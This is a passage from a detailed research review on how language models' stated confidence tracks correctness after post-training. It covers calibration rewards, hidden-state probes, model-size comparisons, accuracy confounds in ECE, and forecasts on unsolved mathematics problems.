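| PolyMath (mathematics in eight languages) | 0.544 | 0.353 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.397 | 0.418 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.504 | 0.357 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.480 | 0.429 | 0.718 |

The base models' scores for the answer alone barely separated right answers from wrong ones on most of the datasets. Their scores for the full response were worse than chance on all five, so the base models tended to assign higher probability to wrong responses than to right ones. Self-consistency was also better calibrated than the base models' scores, except on WebQuestions, where their full-response scores had lower calibration error.

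Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is too unlike the base model's usual text for its probabilities to reflect correctness. The type of question can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues succeeded on TriviaQA with ordinary chat models. There is a further problem on GSM8K, where the Qwen3 models got about 91% of the problems right but the calibration error of the answer-only score was 0.807. The base models must therefore have given most of the correct answers a very low probability. Without the working, a base model can't predict the result of a calculation. Its confidence then reflects how likely it was to produce that answer itself, which is a poor estimate of the accuracy of a model that has become much better at the task.

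The method in the self-consistency column separates right answers from wrong ones well without using labels or a base model. In a wider test of nine reasoning models, its average AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.655 for the models' token probabilities and 0.635 for their stated confidence. Heavy post-training had therefore left a good deal of information about correctness in these models, though extracting it took many samples.

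### Reading the hidden states

Sampling 100 answers is expensive, so several researchers have tried to read the same information from inside the model. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map that takes the post-trained model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token, and predicts what the base model's state would have been:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}}=W\,h_{\text{post-trained}}+b$$

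They then passed the result through the base model's output layer to get token probabilities. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.186, close to the 0.164 from running the whole base model. The map also worked on other datasets, with no loss of calibration on average.

Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely destroy calibration information. Their argument holds up to a point. The base model helped to fit the map's parameters, W and b, but once these are fixed, any information in the repaired confidence about a new question must come from the post-trained model's own state. However, the study reports no AUROC, and a single temperature fitted with labels had a lower Brier score than the map in all 12 combinations of model and dataset with written answers, though in none of the three on MMLU. For written answers, the results therefore show that the map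 improved the level of confidence, but not that it improved how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

Zollo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the end of a response to predict whether a second response would give the same answer. After a further correction step, the classifier predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.708, although it had never been given the correct answers. A version trained on labelled answers reached 0.732. Both did better than stated confidence, which reached 0.635. This gap fits the earlier finding that stated confidence and internal information about accuracy lie along almost unrelated directions in a model's activations.

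When the classifier used hidden states from a different model, Gemma 3 4B, which had only read the question and response, instead of the model's own, the AUROC was 0.705. Most of what the classifier found may therefore be visible to any capable reader, such as how obscure the question is or how hesitant the reasoning sounds. The classifier's results show that stated confidence leaves out available information, but not that the model had private knowledge of its own limits.

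The same study also shows that calibration can improve without better discrimination. Using agreement between pairs of responses to correct the models' token probabilities lowered average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, while AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning so that it also depends on stated confidence. Leng and colleagues had done this using a reward model's scores, whereas this method checks each answer against a known one. The model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

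$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a reward of 0.99 for a right answer with 90% confidence and −0.81 for a wrong answer with the same confidence.

To see why honesty pays, let p be the chance that the answer is right. The average reward is then

$$p-\bigl[\,p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\,\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and 0.24 if it states 95%.

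The reward needs its correctness term. With only the squared error, an answer with an accurate confidence of 60% would earn −0.24 on average, while nonsense with zero confidence would earn 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. Replacing the squared error with log loss carries a similar risk even if the correctness term is kept, because the same 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average. One model trained with that reward gave up on a simple guessing task, but another trained on real questions did not.

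Their main experiments used HotpotQA, where each question comes with several paragraphs and answering it requires combining facts from two of them. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the training data would include questions the model could not be sure about. The last column gives the Brier score the model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

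| Model on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct, at the start | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After RLVR | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| After RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, at the start | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
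| After RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

RLVR halved OLMo 2's ECE by raising its accuracy 45 points, while its average stated confidence rose from about 95% to nearly 100%. RLCR then brought ECE down to 0.09, but AUROC was only 0.58, barely above the starting model's 0.55. The Brier score after RLCR was no better than if the model had stated 61% confidence for every answer. On this test, RLCR mostly brought OLMo 2's average confidence in line with its accuracy and did little to make its confidence higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

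Qwen2.5 learned more. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.69, and its Brier score was clearly better than a constant confidence would give. Both models also improved on six datasets they weren't trained on, including TriviaQA, GPQA and GSM8K. Average AUROC across the six rose from 0.54 to 0.68 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.56 to 0.65 for OLMo 2. Training on HotpotQA can't have taught the models which of their trivia answers were wrong, so they probably had some of this information already and learned to state it. They may also have learned general warning signs, such as an unfamiliar name in the question.

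The RLVR version of Qwen2.5 gives more direct evidence that the information was kept. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, which is no better than chance. The probabilities it gave to the tokens of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. Those probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but they still tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

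After RLVR on mathematics problems, however, the probabilities of the answer tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.52, probably because the written reasoning had already settled the answer. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained on labelled solutions to spot errors, reached 0.78, so the solutions did contain signs of whether they were right. RLCR reached 0.67, or 0.78 after a short stage of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty.

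Asking for such an analysis is not enough by itself. Giving the RLVR model the RLCR prompt on HotpotQA lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was still only 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis.

### How the starting model limits the repair

RLCR worked less well on Qwen3-8B than on Qwen2.5. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 61.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, about as many as Qwen2.5 did after training. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE only from 0.34 to 0.23 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58.

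Damani and colleagues also trained the RLVR version of Qwen2.5 with a reward for calibration alone, leaving its reasoning and answers unchanged. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they trained the base model on correctness and calibration together. They suggest that RLVR may have narrowed the model's range of outputs, making it a poor starting point.

This kind of training can reinforce a confidence value only if the model sometimes states it. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question. If a model states 95% in 99 out of 100 responses, only about 27% of groups that size will contain any other value. In the remaining groups, all right answers earn one reward and all wrong answers earn another, so comparing the responses doesn't favour a lower number. A model that almost always states 95% could therefore stay overconfident for a long time,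 even if honest confidence would maximize its reward and its hidden states or repeated answers contain a better estimate.

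## Large and small models compared after post-training

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), an early test of GPT-4, suggested that larger chat models may be better calibrated. Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. When that probability was about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%.

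Overall, GPT-3.5 answered between 49% and 59% of the questions correctly, depending on the question set and the prompt, so a probability of 0.96 gave almost no information about whether it was right. GPT-4 answered 84% to 87% correctly, and somewhat more when its probability was high. But OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and the two differ in training data and post-training. OpenAI's own plots had shown that the post-trained GPT-4 was much worse calibrated than its base model, so the medical comparison shows only that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

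### Commercial models of different sizes

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, and the team kept them private so no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions are about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter require precise calculation, and others ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest are about facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer.

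Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier, constant confidence |
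|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
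| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Within each generation, the larger model was more accurate and had the lower Brier score, but it did not always do better on the other measures in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a higher ECE than the smaller models in their generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than a constant confidence would have, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better. GPT-5 Nano beat its constant-confidence score by 0.075, and the full GPT-5 beat its own by 0.062. The larger Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better than their smaller counterparts on this comparison.

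GPT-5 Nano's result calls for some caution because the model refused to answer 18.7% of the time, more than any other model. Most refusals in the study concerned the wording of copyrighted books. The study scores a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated by design and penalized far less than a confident mistake.

More reasoning effort mostly helped. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. At the low setting it scored worse than GPT-5 Mini and Nano, though the differences are no bigger than the variation between runs.

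The Claude models improved with each release at both sizes. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models, although it may also be smaller than either.

The benchmark has only 200 questions, so a model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, and asking the same questions three times doesn't reduce it. The human score comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it can't show how people in general would do. The prompt also included the hint that 25 means a random guess, which is the right reply to many of the questions, so a model that follows the hint on the unknowable questions gains a good deal.

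### How accuracy distorts the comparison

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that comparisons like these mix up calibration with accuracy. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q, its ECE is just the gap between q and its accuracy a, as with the collapsed models. Its Brier score depends on accuracy too:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=q^2+a\,(1-2q)$$

Two models that always say 0.9 get very different scores if one of them knows more:

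| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.9 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The second model looks much better calibrated, but both models assign confidence in the same way, and neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

The same thing happens with models whose confidence does vary. Let μ₁ be a model's average confidence when it is right and μ₀ its average when it is wrong. If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, which works out as

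$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mu_0-a\,\bigl[\,1-(\mu_1-\mu_0)\,\bigr]$$

If a model's average confidence is 0.95 on correct answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy lowers ECE by 0.18 even if both averages stay the same.

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in eight pairs of models on five tests. Three pairs differed in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion. The other five each compared a single model at two levels of reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of pair and test, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so a model with a larger lead in accuracy tended to have a larger lead in calibration too. Since 25 of the 40 points come from the reasoning pairs, the correlation isn't specific to size.

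They then compared the models in three ways that control for accuracy:

- **Shared outcomes.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the total. Both models then have the same accuracy.
- **Reweighting.** They kept all the questions but weighted the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matched the other's. To bring a model from 80% down to 50%, each right answer counts 0.625 times and each wrong one 2.5 times. In the example above, both models would then have an ECE of 0.40.
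- **Shared candidates.** Both models rated the same pool of answers, which contained one answer from each of them.

In 265 of 720 comparisons, the model that was ahead without any control fell behind when a control was applied. Of these reversals, 122 held up in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions. For pairs of models that differed in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the confidence read-out, the score and the type of control. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracy differed by less than ten percentage points, as one would expect if accuracy was the cause.

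### What is left of the larger models' lead

The table shows how much lower the larger model's ECE was on the study's two biggest tests, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro. A negative number means the smaller model had the lower ECE. "Agreement" is the share of ten responses that matched the first one.

| Read-out and models | No control | Shared outcomes | Reweighting | Shared candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
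| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| Stated, Qwen2.5 | 0.122 | −0.006 | −0.072 | 0.098 |
| Stated, Llama 3.1 | 0.110 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| P(True), Qwen2.5 | 0.084 | 0.007 | −0.066 | 0.110 |
| P(True), Llama 3.1 | 0.095 | −0.035 | −0.048 | 0.032 |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5 | −0.027 | −0.021 | −0.138 | −0.146 |
| Agreement, Llama 3.1 | 0.024 | 0.141 | 0.076 | −0.084 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | |
| Stated, Qwen2.5 | 0.218 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
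| Stated, Llama 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| P(True), Qwen2.5 | 0.135 | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.088 |
| P(True), Llama 3.1 | −0.004 | −0.181 | −0.176 | −0.082 |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5 | 0.073 | −0.072 | −0.058 | −0.008 |
| Agreement, Llama 3.1 | 0.018 | −0.088 | −0.091 | −0.057 |

If both Qwen2.5 models were overconfident throughout MMLU-Pro, the small one stated 94% confidence on average and the large one 95%. The small model was right 49.0% of the time and the large one 71.6%, and this difference in accuracy accounts for nearly all of the difference in ECE. With Llama 3.1, however, the larger model keeps more than half of its lead on the same test under every control.

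The Qwen2.5 result also held when answers could earn partial credit. Without a control, the 72B model's ECE was lower than the 7B model's by 0.058 on instruction-following tasks and 0.080 on programming tasks. With shared outcomes or reweighting as the control, the 7B model had the lower ECE on both.

The gpt-oss pair is harder to judge because each model's controlled scores in the published tables come from a comparison with its own low-effort version, so the two sizes were not matched with each other. If the reversal counts include these scores, the counts are only approximate. The uncontrolled scores are more useful here because the two models' accuracy differed by only 1.5 to 7.1 points on three of the five tests. On those three, the ECEs of their stated confidence were within 0.02 of each other.

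Reweighting is also biased, because it penalizes an accurate model for the high confidence that its accuracy justified. For example, a model that always says 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting it to 50% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30. A model that always says 0.5 and is right 50% of the time keeps its ECE of zero. A reversal shows that the larger model's lead came from making fewer mistakes, not from being less confident in the ones it made, but it doesn't prove that the smaller model is better calibrated. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default. AUROC, which they don't report, would be a simpler check because it doesn't change when all right answers get one weight and all wrong answers get another.

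Comparing the models on shared candidates avoids this bias, since both rate the same answers. In this comparison, the larger model did better in all four rows for stated confidence and in three of the four for P(True). This fits the earlier finding that larger base models are better at judging a given set of answers.

These results most weaken the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. At a probability of 0.96, GPT-4 was right 38 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, but it was also right 27 to 35 points more often on the exams as a whole. The results also weaken the claim that model size by itself improves Brier scores on *Confidence Bench*, where the larger model was always more accurate.

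This problem affects the size trends in base models less. It mainly affects models that are already overconfident, because a model whose confidence follows its accuracy has a low ECE whether it is right 30% or 90% of the time. Accuracy barely changed in the Pythia comparison on MMLU, and the problem does not apply to the rise in AUROC. Even without a control, the agreement scores in the table show no consistent advantage for the larger model, which matches the null result for semantic confidence.

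### Discrimination in small and large models

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, September 2026) measured discrimination directly in five post-trained models, using TruthfulQA, MMLU and the medical questions of MedMCQA. The models wrote their own answers, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether these matched the reference answers.

The study tested nine confidence scores. One was ordinary P(True), and two used the probability of the answer's tokens. For the other six, the model wrote four answers, then chose among them, rated them one at a time, or did both. Each cell below gives the AUROC of P(True), then that of the best of the nine scores.

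| Model | Accuracy, MMLU | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.8% | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.1% | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (about 4B) | 38.5% | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.9% | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.74 |

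Accuracy generally rose with size, but AUROC did not. On MMLU, the 3B model had the highest AUROC of the five, although it answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a small model's confidence can be as reliable as a large one's. They call their score calibration, although it measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

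The choice of score often affected AUROC more than the choice of model. For Ministral on MMLU, AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 depending on the score. Adding "None of the above" to the list of the model's own answers, and treating a high probability for that option as a sign of doubt, usually improved AUROC. For gpt-oss-120b, P(True) had an AUROC at chance on all three tests, while the probability of the model's answer tokens reached an AUROC of 0.74 on MedMCQA. The gpt-oss models had also put almost all their probability on one letter in the study of answer-letter probabilities, so the question format may hide information that the model has.

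The study can't isolate the effect of size, because each size comes from a different model family with its own post-training. The researchers chose different families on purpose, but good post-training of the 3B model or poor post-training of the 120B model would hide a real size effect. Picking the best of nine scores after seeing the results also tends to make the models look more alike.

Each model rated its own answers, and a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A large model may therefore be better at judging answers than a small one with the same AUROC.

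Larger models weren't better at predicting their success before answering, either. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. They scored the choices with macro F1, which averages how well a model picks out the problems it can solve and the ones it can't. On mathematics, the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51. OLMo 2 scored 0.74 with 7 billion parameters and 0.67 with 13 billion. Training the models to make this choice with reinforcement learning raised all six scores to between 0.75 and 0.89, again with no benefit from size. Macro F1 depends partly on how many problems a model can solve, so small differences between sizes mean little.

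### Reasoning models and chat models

Some of the clearest evidence for a difference between post-trained models comes from LifeEval, a test on which they were about equally accurate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) created it for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which compared five reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, with six chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for every guess, so the researchers could make the task harder or easier without changing the subject.

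| LifeEval, group averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score (at best 56.8%) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The two groups' accuracy scores are too close to explain a fourfold difference in ECE. The correlation shows that the reasoning models' confidence also followed the difficulty of each question much more closely, so they weren't just stating lower numbers. Every model was prompted to reason step by step, so writing out some reasoning is not enough to match the reasoning models' calibration.

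But the two groups differ in more than reasoning. The reasoning group includes Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the chat group includes the older Claude Haiku 3 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. LifeEval also tests an unusual kind of self-assessment, because the uncertainty comes from human mortality and a model that has memorized the life tables can calculate the right confidence. A model may need a different ability to judge whether its answer to a trivia question is correct.

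On this test, Llama 3.1 70B was worse calibrated than Llama 3.1 8B, with an ECE of 0.185 compared with 0.142, although its guesses were better. Its average confidence was 72%, compared with 60% for the 8B model.

Michael and colleagues also found that confidence changed less than accuracy as questions became harder, as psychologists have found in people. On average, the models gave their guesses a 34.2% chance of being within one year of the truth, but the true probability was 9.6%. They gave their guesses an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, and the true probability was 92.0%. Across all six of the study's question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Whether a study finds overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard its questions are, for the same reason that a more accurate model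 looks better calibrated.

When reasoning does change accuracy, its benefit for calibration is less certain. In the five reasoning pairs of *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, controlling for accuracy reversed the calibration ranking in up to 65% of cases, depending on how confidence was read out and how accuracy was controlled for. Reasoning sometimes raised ECE even without controlling for accuracy. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 31.3% to 41.6%, but it also raised the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.376 to 0.528.

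### Forecasting success on unsolved problems

By 2026, models could attempt unsolved problems, so researchers could test self-assessment without any risk that the model had already seen the answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Before the main attempt, on August 12, the model stated a probability of success for each. It then worked on them until September 1, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

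The researchers excluded 13 of the 100 entries that turned out to be already solved, flawed or too vague to be true or false. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by computer. Its average forecast was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, compared with a Brier score of 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
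|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high but still useful for choosing which problems to work on. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, and they were not all independent. One line of argument settled three related problems, and another settled two.

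Letting the model choose the problems makes the gap between forecast and outcome larger than it would be on a typical set. The model chose only problems it rated at 50% or more, so its average forecast could not fall below 50%, however hard the problems were. Choosing this way also favours problems that the model overrated. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and it randomly assigns a forecast of 5% to 900 of them and 55% to the other 100. Its average forecast is 10%, which is correct. But a list of problems rated at 50% or more would contain only the 100 overrated ones, and the average forecast on that list would be 45 percentage points too high.

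The request for exactly 100 problems may have raised the forecasts further. If the model would otherwise have rated only 40 problems at 50% or higher, it would have had to raise others to 50% to complete the list. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts were below 60%, just above the minimum.

The forecasts were overconfident even given this selection, because a model that was calibrated at every level of confidence would have solved about 54 of these 87 problems, whoever chose them. The model also had nearly three weeks, far more than the one or two sessions it had been asked to assume. But because of the selection, the gap of 0.51 can't be used to estimate the model's overconfidence on open problems in general. The selection may also make the model's discrimination look worse than it is, because the list leaves out every problem the model would have rated as hopeless, and those might have been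 the easiest to tell apart from the ones it solved.
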